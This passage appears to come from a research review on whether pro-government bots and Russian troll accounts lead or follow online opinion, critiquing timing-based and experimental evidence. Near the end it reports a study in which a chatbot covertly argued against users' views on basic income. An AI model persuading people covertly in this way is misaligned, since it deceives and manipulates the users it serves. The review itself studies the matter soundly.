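expected tweets = exp(β₀ᵢ + β₁ᵢ Protestₜ + β₂ᵢ Onlineₜ + β₃ᵢ Placeboₜ + month effect)

Protest, Online and Placebo equal one on a day of that kind and zero otherwise. The placebo days are ten random days away from any protest, included to show how much bot activity varies by chance. Each bot has its own coefficients, and the month effect accounts for slow changes in how much all the bots posted. With a Bonferroni correction for 191 tests, a result needed a p-value below about 0.0003 to count as significant.

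| Change per bot | Online surge | Street protest |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets | About one more | About a quarter of a tweet more |
| Range of accounts retweeted | Wider | Wider, with about half the effect |
| Tweets mentioning Vladimir Putin | About half a tweet more | Fewer |
| Tweets mentioning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny | Barely different from placebo days | Slightly more |

The researchers estimate that a surge affected total tweets 2.7 times as much as a protest did, so the figures of one tweet and a quarter of a tweet must be rounded. Across all 1,516 bots, a surge brought roughly 1,500 extra tweets a day. The researchers treat this as a lower bound, because there were around 30,000 pro-government bots by an earlier estimate.

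One extra tweet is a large change for these bots. The 1,516 bots posted a million tweets over four years, or about half a tweet per bot per day, so if all of them were active throughout, one extra tweet roughly tripled a bot's daily output. This weakens one of the researchers' reasons for doubting that the bots were programmed to react to activists automatically, which was that a fivefold rise in the activists' tweets went with only one more tweet per bot. In percentage terms, the two rises are much closer. Whether a manager or a script responded to the activists doesn't affect the question of who leads, though.

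It is unclear whether the activists moved first, because the data are daily and do not show the order of events within a day. The effect of a surge dropped when the researchers included the days around it. This suggests a reaction lasting about a day, but an event that both sides reacted to would produce the same pattern. For example, Boris Nemtsov, an opposition politician and one of the 15 account holders, was assassinated near the Kremlin in 2015. A killing like that would set off opposition journalists and pro-government bots at once. The placebo days do not test this explanation, because they are ordinary days rather than days with big news. The researchers checked what people tweeted about on protest days and found only protests and their causes, but they do not report the same check for online surges.

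The sampling method could also produce part of the effect. The collection contains only tweets with political keywords, and many Russian bots tweet things that resemble headlines. When politics dominates the news, more headlines contain those keywords, so more of a bot's tweets enter the collection even if it posts no more than usual.

The pattern of the bots' reactions is more convincing evidence than the timing. Street protests are also big news, yet the bots reacted to them less. They tweeted less about Putin on protest days and more on surge days. Bots that only passed on the news would probably not do that. The researchers conclude that operators used bots mainly to compete for attention online, and less to keep people off the streets. They also point out that bot managers may not work for the government. A manager who wants funding or favours can use a busy day to show loyalty, whether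 or not anyone believes the tweets.

The human accounts in this study are 15 prominent ones belonging to activists, journalists and media. The study is therefore good evidence that pro-government bots respond to organised critics, but much weaker evidence that they respond to public mood.

### How a reacting government produces a two-way result

If a government adjusts its bots in response to public opinion, the bots can appear influential even if they persuade nobody. Suppose nine-tenths of any departure from the usual public mood carries over to the next day. Human tweets reflect the mood with some noise. Officials estimate the mood from equally noisy polls and police reports, and set the bots' output according to their estimate for the previous day.

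In a two-way Granger test on a long daily series, past human tweets would reduce the unexplained variation in bot activity by about 12%, correctly showing that the bots follow the public. But past bot activity would also reduce the unexplained variation in human tweets by about 2%, because the officials' polls contain information about the public mood that the tweets lack. With four years of daily data and seven lags, that 2% gives an F statistic of about 4.7, well above the significance threshold of 2.0, so a researcher would report influence in both directions.

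Officials also know their own plans. If they decide on Monday to arrest an opposition leader on Wednesday, and switch on the bots on Tuesday in preparation, bot activity will predict Wednesday's anger even though the arrest caused it.

A government's reactions to public mood can also hide a real influence of its bots. Suppose the bots do calm people, and operators use them whenever they expect trouble. If the operators use just enough each time, human tone stays flat while bot activity rises and falls, and the test finds no connection.

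### Which words the Internet Research Agency used first

Studies of the Internet Research Agency (IRA) avoid much of the labelling problem because Twitter itself identified the accounts, though it has not explained how. In *Who Let The Trolls Out?*, Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018) assume that Twitter wrongly identified almost no accounts, but they do not know how many it missed. The accounts were mainly trolls, though software did some of the posting. In their early years they tweeted almost entirely through twitterfeed, a service that posted items from news feeds automatically.

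*Leaders or Followers?*, by Balasubramanian, Bilgic and colleagues, compared IRA accounts in 2016 and 2017 with those of 526 members of Congress, 976 journalists and 71,128 ordinary users who followed at least one of those politicians or journalists. The abstract gives 3,613 IRA accounts, but the data section gives 1,635, which fits the paper's total of 74,265 accounts across all four groups.

For each of 8,535 words, the researchers counted every hour how many accounts in a group had used the word in the previous 24 hours. They marked the three steepest hourly rises as "spikes". If a word spiked in one group and then in another within four days, they recorded the earlier group as the leader. This produced 10,599 pairs of spikes, which they sorted into 20 subjects.

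The IRA led in about 35% of the pairs about the election and in under 5% of those about the military. It also led relatively often on race and entertainment, and usually followed on health policy and violent attacks. It tweeted a great deal about violent attacks but was rarely early. The results against each group were:

| Compared with | IRA led more often on | IRA followed more often on |
|---|---|---|
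| Members of Congress | Most subjects, including immigration | The military, protests, violent attacks |
| Journalists | Climate change, health policy, the election, entertainment | Technology, gun policy, the economy, the military, tributes to the dead |
| Ordinary users | None | Every subject, though the IRA led on the election over 40% of the time |

Some of these results are based on few cases. The IRA led members of Congress on immigration in 16 of 22 pairs. If each group were equally likely to lead, a split at least that uneven would happen about 5% of the time. The study makes 60 such comparisons.

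The researchers kept only words that appeared in at least 50 IRA tweets. This favours the IRA, because it leaves out conversations that the IRA ignored and so could not have led. On the other hand, a spike marks the steepest rise in a word's use, which can come well after the first mention, so a group that raised a subject gradually may count as a follower.

One of the researchers' own examples shows that a lead can be weak evidence of influence. Use of the word "march" by IRA accounts spiked on 19 January 2017, two days before the Women's March in Washington. In the four days after the spike, 1,860 ordinary users tweeted the word, and the researchers count all of them towards the IRA's "potential impact". But organisers had announced the march weeks earlier, and people would have tweeted about it without the IRA.

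Balasubramanian and colleagues say that coming first is not enough to establish cause. They treat an early spike mainly as a sign of where the IRA put its effort. This seems right, because an operation that wants to influence an election can be expected to post about it early, whether or not it succeeds.

### Attributing posts with a Hawkes process

The word-spike method keeps only a few moments from each conversation. A Hawkes process uses the time of every post. It treats a post as an event that raises the chance of further posts for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. Alvari and Shakarian (2019), in *Hawkes Process for Understanding the Influence of Pathogenic Social Media Accounts*, give this form for several groups that can affect one another:

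λᵤ(t) = μᵤ + Σ aᵤᵥ × we^(−w(t − tᵢ))

Here λᵤ(t) is the rate at which group u is posting at time t, for example in posts per hour. The sum covers every earlier post i, made at time tᵢ by a member of some group v. The other terms are:

- μᵤ, the background rate, at which group u would post without any earlier posts to react to;
- aᵤᵥ, the average number of posts in group u that a single post in group v directly sets off;
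- w, which controls how fast the effect fades.

If aᵤᵥ is zero, past posts in group v do not help predict posts in group u. The model therefore applies Granger's idea to the times of individual events.

Suppose an ordinary user tweets a link at noon. A troll had tweeted it at 11:30, and another ordinary user at 10:00. Let the background rate for ordinary users be 0.05 posts per hour, let a troll's post set off 0.1 posts by ordinary users on average and an ordinary user's post 0.5, and let w be 1 per hour. The rate at noon has three parts:

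| Possible source of the noon tweet | Contribution to the rate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.05 | 28% |
| Troll at 11:30 | 0.1 × e^(−0.5) = 0.061 | 34% |
| Ordinary user at 10:00 | 0.5 × e^(−2) = 0.068 | 38% |

Nobody knows why the person tweeted the link, but the model assigns the troll 34% of the credit. Adding up such shares over thousands of posts gives an estimate of the trolls' total influence. The estimate can also include indirect influence. If a troll probably prompted the 10:00 tweet, some of that tweet's 38% goes to the trolls too.

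### How many links and images the trolls spread

In *Disinformation Warfare*, Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018) made an early estimate of how much trolls from Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) influenced what others posted. They found 27,000 tweets by about 1,000 IRA accounts in Twitter's free 1% sample. They fitted a separate Hawkes model to each link the trolls had posted, with four groups: the trolls, other Twitter users, Reddit, and /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The trolls accounted for an estimated 0.01% of other users' posts of those links on Twitter, 0.62% on Reddit and 0.93% on /pol/.

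The researchers treat links to RT, the Russian state broadcaster, as an exception because the trolls' influence on Twitter was about four times as large for RT as for other news sources. But the trolls posted only 19 RT links, once each. Other Twitter users in the sample posted RT links 118 times, so the trolls' influence amounts to about three of those tweets.

*Who Let The Trolls Out?* (Zannettou et al.) used Twitter's full archive of the IRA accounts, added Gab, a small network popular with the far right, and treated r/The_Donald, a Reddit forum for Trump supporters, as a separate group. The estimate for Twitter rose from 0.01% to 1.29%, partly because the archive had 151,222 troll posts with links, compared with 1,461 in the earlier data. The earlier estimate was also very low because 861 links had appeared in 1.5 million ordinary tweets, most of which had little to do with the trolls.

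In *Characterizing the Use of Images in State-Sponsored Information Warfare Operations* (2019), the same researchers repeated the analysis with 90,000 images the trolls posted. The table gives the trolls' share of the posts in each place and the number of posts there that the model attributes to every 100 troll posts. Some of the per-100 figures are calculated from the published shares and counts.

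| Where the posts appeared | Links: trolls' share | Links: per 100 troll posts | Images: trolls' share | Images: per 100 troll posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, other users | 1.29% | 10.4 | 0.8% | 6.5 |
| Gab | 1.9% | 3.2 | 2.3% | 0.7 |
| /pol/ | 1.08% | 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.4 |
| All groups outside the trolls | – | 17 | – | 11.3 |

The trolls' political images spread more than their other images. Every 100 troll posts of images related to the Democratic party led to about 24 posts elsewhere, compared with about 26 for the Republican party. Images posted by users of r/The_Donald spread even more, with every 100 posts of images of all kinds leading to 68 posts elsewhere.

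The trolls also followed. In the link data, the model attributes 7% of the trolls' posts to the influence of other Twitter users and 4% to Reddit. For images of Republicans, other groups account for 28% of the trolls' posts, while the trolls account for 1.2% of other Twitter users' posts. Because there were so few trolls, they were mostly followers by these shares but leaders in influence per post. Every 100 troll links led to about 10 tweets by others, while every 100 links tweeted by other Twitter users led to about one troll post.

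Both comparisons are skewed because the researchers had every troll tweet but only 1% of everyone else's. The true number of ordinary tweets per troll post could be about a hundred times higher than the table shows. The estimate of how much trolls follow others is probably also too low, since the model cannot measure the influence of the 99% of ordinary tweets missing from the data.

Sharing a link is also weak evidence of opinion. *Who Let The Trolls Out?* includes accounts that Twitter attributed to Iran, which opposed Trump. Their largest share was 1.52%, on r/The_Donald, which the researchers call ironic. The Iranian accounts' links were posted there only 971 times, so 1.52% is about 15 posts, and some of the people who posted the links may have wanted to mock them.

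### Why unobserved news distorts these estimates

Zannettou and colleagues argue that the background rate covers sources outside the model, such as Facebook or a reader who finds an article on her own. This works if outside interest is steady, but interest in a news story usually isn't. Suppose people post a link 50 times in the three hours after publication and ten more times over the next three months. The average rate is about 0.03 posts an hour over the whole period, but about 17 an hour in the first three hours. A constant background rate cannot explain that burst, so the model has to treat the posts as causing one another.

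In the noon example, suppose a news alert a few minutes earlier had raised the background rate from 0.05 to one post per hour. The troll's share of the credit would fall from 34% to about 5%. A researcher who did not know about the alert would overstate the troll's influence on that tweet sixfold, and the estimates of a would also be too high.

As in a Granger test, the error overstates the influence of the accounts that react fastest. Many IRA accounts posed as local news outlets, and some posted automatically from news feeds, so they could often share a headline before ordinary readers did. Part of their measured influence on links therefore reflects their speed.

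The model leaves out the outlet that published the story. In the image study, the shares for political images add up to 100% across the model's six groups, with nothing left for newspapers or television. If a troll was the first in the data to post a *Washington Post* article, the model attributes many of the later posts to the trolls, though other people would probably have posted it anyway.

Researchers could reduce the problem by adding news organisations' accounts as another group, or by letting the background rate rise when a story breaks. They could also look for changes in IRA activity that American news cannot explain, such as those on Russian public holidays.

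### Coordinated accounts in retweet cascades

Retweets are a more direct record of who passed on what, but Twitter's data link each retweet only to the original post. If Ben retweets Anna, and Carla sees the post because of Ben and retweets it, the data connect both of them directly to Anna. To reconstruct the path, researchers commonly assume that Carla copied the most recent earlier retweeter she follows. This produces a tree, called a cascade, with the original post at the root.

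Di Marco, Brunetti and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Evaluation of Nodes Influence in Information Cascades*, used such trees to measure the influence of coordinated accounts in the 2019 British general election. Using the same tweets and labels as Cinelli and colleagues, they counted the ordinary accounts that had retweeted directly from a coordinated one. For example, if ten accounts retweet a coordinated account's post and one of the ten is also coordinated, the original account has an influence of nine. If three ordinary accounts then retweet from the second coordinated account, the total influence of the coordinated accounts is 12.

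The researchers compared the actual total with the highest total possible if the coordinated accounts had occupied other positions in the same tree. The actual total was far lower. There were too few coordinated accounts, and their positions looked much like a random arrangement.

In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026), Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues present an exact method for finding the best positions for a fixed number of accounts. They applied it to 4,116 of the election cascades, each with at least 15 accounts and at least one coordinated account. In small cascades with few coordinated accounts, some of those accounts came close to the best possible result. In large cascades, coordinated accounts typically achieved about 10% of it.

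The 10% figure may understate the coordinated accounts' influence, because the best position is usually the root of the tree, which belongs to the politician or newspaper that wrote the tweet. Cinelli and colleagues' method also selects habitual retweeters, who seldom start large cascades. The figure leaves out indirect effects, such as when a hundred coordinated retweets make a post look popular or lead Twitter to show it to more people, who then copy it from someone else.

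Di Marco and colleagues got a very different result when they studied campaigns that Twitter had attributed to governments. For each campaign, they built a network that connects two accounts if one retweeted the other. They then simulated the spread of a message from the state-run accounts, with a 30% chance of passing along each connection. For comparison, they also started the message from the same number of the network's most central accounts, and from randomly chosen accounts.

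In most Iranian campaigns, and in those from Ecuador and Cuba, the message spread about as far from the state-run accounts as from the most central ones, or further. State-run accounts from Russia, China and Thailand spread it less far. The ranking of the three starting points stayed much the same when the researchers varied the 30% from 10% to 90%. The number of state-run accounts in a network did not explain the differences (correlation 0.14, p = 0.61).

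The simulation measures how far a message could travel, which Di Marco and colleagues call "structural diffusion potential". It ignores what the message was about, when people were online and what Twitter showed them. The data cover only the campaigns' own accounts and users who shared their hashtags, so the state-run accounts probably look more central than they would in Twitter as a whole. State-run accounts make up 37% of the United Arab Emirates network. Central accounts are also a weaker benchmark than they seem, because they tend to be connected to one another and so reach many of the same people.

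The ranking of countries conflicts with the Hawkes estimates, in which Russian trolls prompted about 10 tweets by other users for every 100 links they posted and Iranian trolls prompted fewer than four. The two methods measure different things, since a well-placed account can post links that nobody wants to share. The campaigns also differ, and two of the four Russian networks in the simulation had 12 or fewer state-run accounts. This evidence is too weak to show which country's accounts are more influential.

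## Evidence that does not rest on timing alone

Most of the evidence so far comes from working out who posted first. The Internet Research Agency's campaign around the 2016 US election is the best case for comparing this evidence with other kinds, because researchers have studied the campaign with a time-series test, a natural experiment and two survey panels.

### Retweets and Trump's polls

In *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls* (2019), Ruck and colleagues fitted a vector autoregression (VAR) to opinion polls and the retweet and like counts of IRA tweets. Rises in retweets came before rises in Donald Trump's polls, with the best fit at a lag of one week. Every 25,000 extra retweets predicted a gain of about one percentage point. The polls did not predict later retweets or likes.

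The test had very little data, with fewer than 45 weeks between 1 January 2016 and election day on 8 November. The researchers controlled for the success of Trump's own Twitter account, which makes at least three series. With four weekly lags of each, the equation for the polls would have 13 parameters and about 40 rows of data. The researchers also had two candidates, two measures of IRA success and a choice of lags, so there were many chances for one combination to look strong.

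A bigger problem is the use of retweets as the predictor, because they measure how other people responded to the trolls' tweets rather than how much the trolls posted. *New study shows Russian propaganda may really have helped Trump* (Dilanian, 2019) reports the study's finding that 91% of the first accounts to retweet IRA tweets were outside the IRA. Many retweets in a given week may therefore reflect enthusiasm among Trump's supporters, which could be an early sign of better polls even if the tweets changed nobody's mind.

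Several things could have raised both series:

- Republicans united behind Trump after the primaries, which raised his polls and enlarged the audience for pro-Trump tweets.
- The Republican convention in July brought a spike in both, and candidates usually gain support after their nomination.
- Interest in politics grew as the election approached.
- American news coverage, which the researchers did not control for, reached voters and Twitter users alike.

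A shared event would also tend to make retweets lead polls by about a week. People retweet within hours of a big story, but pollsters need days to interview people and publish, and polling averages include older polls. The polls would then not predict the retweets, so the lack of a reverse effect does little to rule out a shared cause.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. One percent of the roughly 245 million US adults is about 2.4 million people, or roughly 100 for each of the 25,000 retweets. The researchers thought it unlikely that the retweets could do this in isolation. Reason's *No, Russian Bots Didn't Cause Trump's Poll Numbers To Increase 1 Percent* (2019) quotes their statement that they were testing "prediction, not causality", which some news coverage ignored.

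Ruck argued in a separate article that the possibility should be taken seriously, because 13% of voters made their final choice in the last week, when the trolls posted the most, and most of those voters chose Trump. But there was also a lot of other news in the last two weeks, including the FBI director's letter about Hillary Clinton's emails, eleven days before the vote.

### Days off in St Petersburg

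A better test would use something that changes how much the trolls post but has no other connection to American politics. Almond, Du and Vogel (2022) used Russian public holidays in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*. IRA staff worked 12-hour shifts at an office, so the researchers counted the English-language tweets that staff posted between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Russian time.

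The main estimate is that trolling fell by 41% on holidays, or roughly 200 tweets a day. The article's abstract gives 35%, a figure from the 2020 working paper, *Russian Holidays Predict Troll Activity 2015-2017*, which had one of the holidays on the wrong date. Trolling did not decline in the days before a holiday, so the drop does not seem to be part of a longer trend.

The researchers then looked at PredictIt, a betting market open only to US citizens, between November 2014 and November 2016. On Russian holidays, the Republicans' implied chance of winning the presidency was about 0.9 points lower than on nearby days, with a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4, and the Democrats' chance was higher by about the same amount. A smaller betting market in Iowa gave similar results. If cutting trolling by a third moves the odds by one point, stopping all of it would move them by about three points,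 or nearer two using the corrected 41% reduction in trolling.

Almond and colleagues also tested whether the tone of Twitter changed on Russian holidays, using an index of the average happiness of words in English-language tweets. They found no detectable change and could rule out changes larger than about 0.01. For comparison, the index rises by 0.056 on US holidays. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on trolls and sentiment, but the index covers all English tweets, so a few hundred fewer troll posts could change the tone of American political tweets without detectably changing the index.

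The betting result can be read as an effect of Russian interference only if Russian holidays do not affect American odds in any other way. That is plausible, because few people betting on PredictIt would be celebrating Russia Day, and even US holidays had no effect on the odds. To attribute the effect to the Twitter trolls in particular, we must also assume that nothing else in the Russian operation paused on those holidays. The researchers reject that assumption, since the IRA also used Facebook and Instagram, and a security company had noticed that a suspected Russian state hacking group stopped work on Russian holidays. So they did not publish an estimate of the effect per tweet.

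The third assumption, that the holidays did not coincide with American news by chance, is the weakest because there are only 15 holidays. An unrelated five-point swing on one holiday would move the average by a third of a point, more than a third of the effect. Several of the 2016 holidays fell on eventful days in the US. Nevada Republicans held their caucuses on 23 February, Michigan held its primaries on 8 March, and a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando on 12 June.

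The holiday dates raise another doubt. Eight of the 15 holidays were in 2015, seven of them before Trump announced his candidacy that June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets*, the IRA's campaign began as a general attempt to undermine the electoral system and came to favour Trump by early 2016. A pause in pro-Trump trolling cannot explain lower Republican odds in the spring of 2015, though a pause in attacks on Clinton might.

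It is also unclear why one day of less trolling would matter to the market. Betting odds forecast the election result, and for most of these holidays the election was many months away. If the trolls were slowly winning votes, a day off would barely change the expected result. A one-day dip and recovery in the odds would make sense only if traders were reacting to what they had just read online.

### People who saw the tweets

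Survey panels follow the same people over time, so they can show whether those who came across IRA tweets changed more than those who did not. *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) matched two surveys from late 2017 with Twitter's records of IRA accounts. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked surveys from the 2016 campaign to the posts in each person's Twitter timeline.

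| | Bail and colleagues | Eady and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week | 1,496 US Twitter users |
| Period | October to November 2017 | April to November 2016 |
| What counted as contact | Liking, retweeting or following a troll, or having a friend mention one | An IRA post in the person's timeline |
| Share with contact | 19% at any time | 63% |
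| Outcomes | Four measures of political attitudes, two of whom people followed | Ideology, eight issues, perceived polarisation and vote |

Bail and colleagues found no significant effect on any of their six outcomes. However, they compared only 44 people who had their first contact with a troll between the two surveys with 1,106 who had none. In a simple comparison of groups that size, the margin of error is about 0.3 standard deviations either way, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. A second test, covering February 2016 to April 2018, also found no significant effect. It included 213 people with contact, which halves the margin, but its only outcome was where people placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative.

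The main test also came at an unfavourable time for the trolls, because Twitter had suspended many IRA accounts in early 2017 and the number active each day had fallen from about 300 to 100.

Eady and colleagues studied the 2016 election and used a broader measure of contact. They estimated that exposure to IRA posts changed Trump's vote among their respondents by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to +0.78. For 17 of 18 measures of issue positions and perceived polarisation, they could reject any relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

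Exposure was concentrated in a small group, with 1% of respondents accounting for 70% of the IRA posts in people's timelines and 10% accounting for 98%. Based on the published totals, the 15 people in the top 1% had about 30,000 IRA posts each over the campaign, while the median person had none in a typical week. In the last month, the average respondent's timeline had about four IRA posts a day, compared with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians. Most of the IRA posts were retweets by ordinary accounts the person followed.

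People who called themselves strong Republicans saw about nine times as many IRA posts as Democrats and independents did. Most of them already preferred Trump and could not shift much further towards him, so the results are weak evidence of how the same posts would have affected undecided voters.

These results are correlations, as Eady and colleagues acknowledge. People choose whom to follow, which was also a problem in the matched-user test of climate protesters. Here, though, the most likely bias would create a false link between exposure and support for Trump, because Republicans were the most exposed and also rallied to Trump during 2016, yet the researchers found no link.

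Eady and colleagues knew which posts a person could have seen in their timeline, but not which ones they looked at.

### Why the polls and the panels disagree

About 21% of American adults used Twitter in 2016. If IRA tweets raised Trump's national polls by one point and affected only Twitter users, his support among those users would have had to rise by nearly five points. The top of Eady and colleagues' interval is 0.78 points among users for the whole campaign, or about 0.16 points across the electorate. The two results are incompatible unless the IRA also reached people who did not see its tweets.

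*The Twitter Exploit* (2018) found that 32 of the 33 major American news outlets it examined had embedded at least one tweet from Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) in a story. Members of Trump's campaign also reposted IRA content. A panel study compares people who had IRA tweets in their timelines with people who did not. Both groups read the news, so the comparison would miss any influence through these channels that affected both equally.

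That route looks too small to explain the poll result, though. *The Twitter Exploit* found 116 articles, and some appeared after the election. The average respondent in the panel had nearly that many news posts in their timeline every day.

A three-point change in the chance of winning requires a much smaller change in votes, which makes the betting result easier to reconcile with the panels. If traders thought the final margin could easily be ten points away from their forecast, a three-point change in the chance of winning would correspond to about 0.4% of voters changing sides. That is more than twice the top of the panel's range for the whole electorate, but Facebook, Instagram or the noise in 15 days of prices could explain the difference.

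The panels deserve far more weight than the polls on whether reading IRA tweets changed the people who read them, because only the panels observe individuals. They are much less informative about whether the whole Russian operation helped Trump, because they leave out other platforms, news coverage and the hacked emails. The holiday design suits that question best, but it needs data from many more days. The poll correlation has little value for either question, because a model fitted to about 40 weeks of data cannot separate the effect of the trolls from the effects of everything else that happened in 2016.

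### Randomised tests of automated persuasion

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of people choosing what they see, because chance decides it. The largest recent ones test chatbots. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it for a median of 14 minutes.

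The AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points compared with a non-political chat. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised it by about eight. In a test where people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

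The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made only about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

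These people had agreed to a conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people have not. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let participants get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

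| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Median words about basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Rise in ratings of the chatbot as trying to persuade | 0.13 | 1.55 |

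The covert chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never came across the subject, even after the researchers added site features that encouraged people to talk about the economy. This partly explains its small effect. But even among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of a conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings to raise the subject heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose chats offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

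Users also noticed. Those with the covert chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

### From chatbots to bots in a feed

A bot in a feed is more like the covert chatbot than the open one. People see its posts while looking for something else and rarely stop to discuss them. A tweet has room for one or two claims, far fewer than the 12 that the AI made in messages of human length. If the effect depends on the number of claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest, a single post should have very little effect.

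Feed bots have some advantages over a covert chatbot, however. They can post about an election all day without waiting for a chance to raise the subject. Thousands of them can also work together to make an opinion look popular, which neither chatbot experiment tested. Bots that run on language models can now answer people who reply to them. Someone who argues with such a bot for 15 minutes is in much the same position as the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, though few people are likely to stay that long outside a paid study.

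The closest randomised test of a bot in a feed is an earlier experiment by Bail and colleagues, which supplied part of the data they used. They paid randomly chosen people to follow a Twitter bot that reposted messages from politicians and other opinion leaders on the opposing side. *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018) reports that Republicans who followed the liberal bot became more conservative. So a bot in a feed can change opinions, but the change may go against its message.

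These experiments measured opinions and donations, so their small effects do not rule out larger effects on the tone and volume of posts, which most of the two-way studies measure. The experiments also tested only one direction. They show that software can influence people under certain conditions, but not whether bots on a real platform follow human moods.

### An experiment that would test direction

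Bail and colleagues wrote that the most valid way to measure the trolls' impact would be to send out troll-style messages in a field experiment, but that doing so would be "highly unethical". A platform could avoid most of this objection by running an experiment that removes bot posts instead, since platforms already remove them.

The platform would fix its list of bots before the experiment, so that no account's label could depend on what it posted during the experiment. It would then divide users into communities that rarely interact, and divide time into blocks, such as days. For each community and block, one coin toss would decide whether to hide bots' posts from people, and a separate toss would decide whether to delay bots' access to human posts. The researchers would compare human posting and tone when bots are hidden and when they are visible, and bot posting and tone when the bots'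 access is delayed and when it is current.

| True arrangement | Human posts when bots are hidden | Bot posts when their view is delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Bots lead | Change | No change |
| Humans lead | No change | Change |
| Feedback | Change | Change |
| Shared news | No change | No change |

Random assignment by coin toss is unrelated to the news, so there is no need to control for news. In the earlier example, where shared news produced a misleading Granger test result, hiding the bots would not change human posting.

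The blocks have to be long because anger lasts. If the platform hid the bots for only ten minutes, people would still be reacting to posts they had already read. The communities have to be fairly separate because people who can't see a bot may still see a friend repeating it, which would make the bots' effect look smaller than it is. The second toss would miss operators who read the site through accounts the platform has not identified.

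The platform could add a short survey to measure opinion as well as tone. A simple experiment would need about 13,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the covert chatbot's. Assigning whole communities rather than individuals would raise that number, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users could still run the experiment.

The second-best option would be for platforms to release the exact time they removed each account. Researchers could then compare people who had been seeing many of the removed accounts with people who had seen few, in the hours before and after the removals. When Twitter published the IRA's tweets, it did not disclose when it had blocked each account, so Almond and colleagues had to try to infer the dates. The comparison would work best if the platform removed known bots in a random order, and not all at the peak of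 a crisis.

The release would also need to include the retweets that disappear with a banned account, which Bail and colleagues could not recover. It would also need records of which posts appeared on whose screen. Neither panel study had these, and X's plan to share public data with researchers would not provide them.
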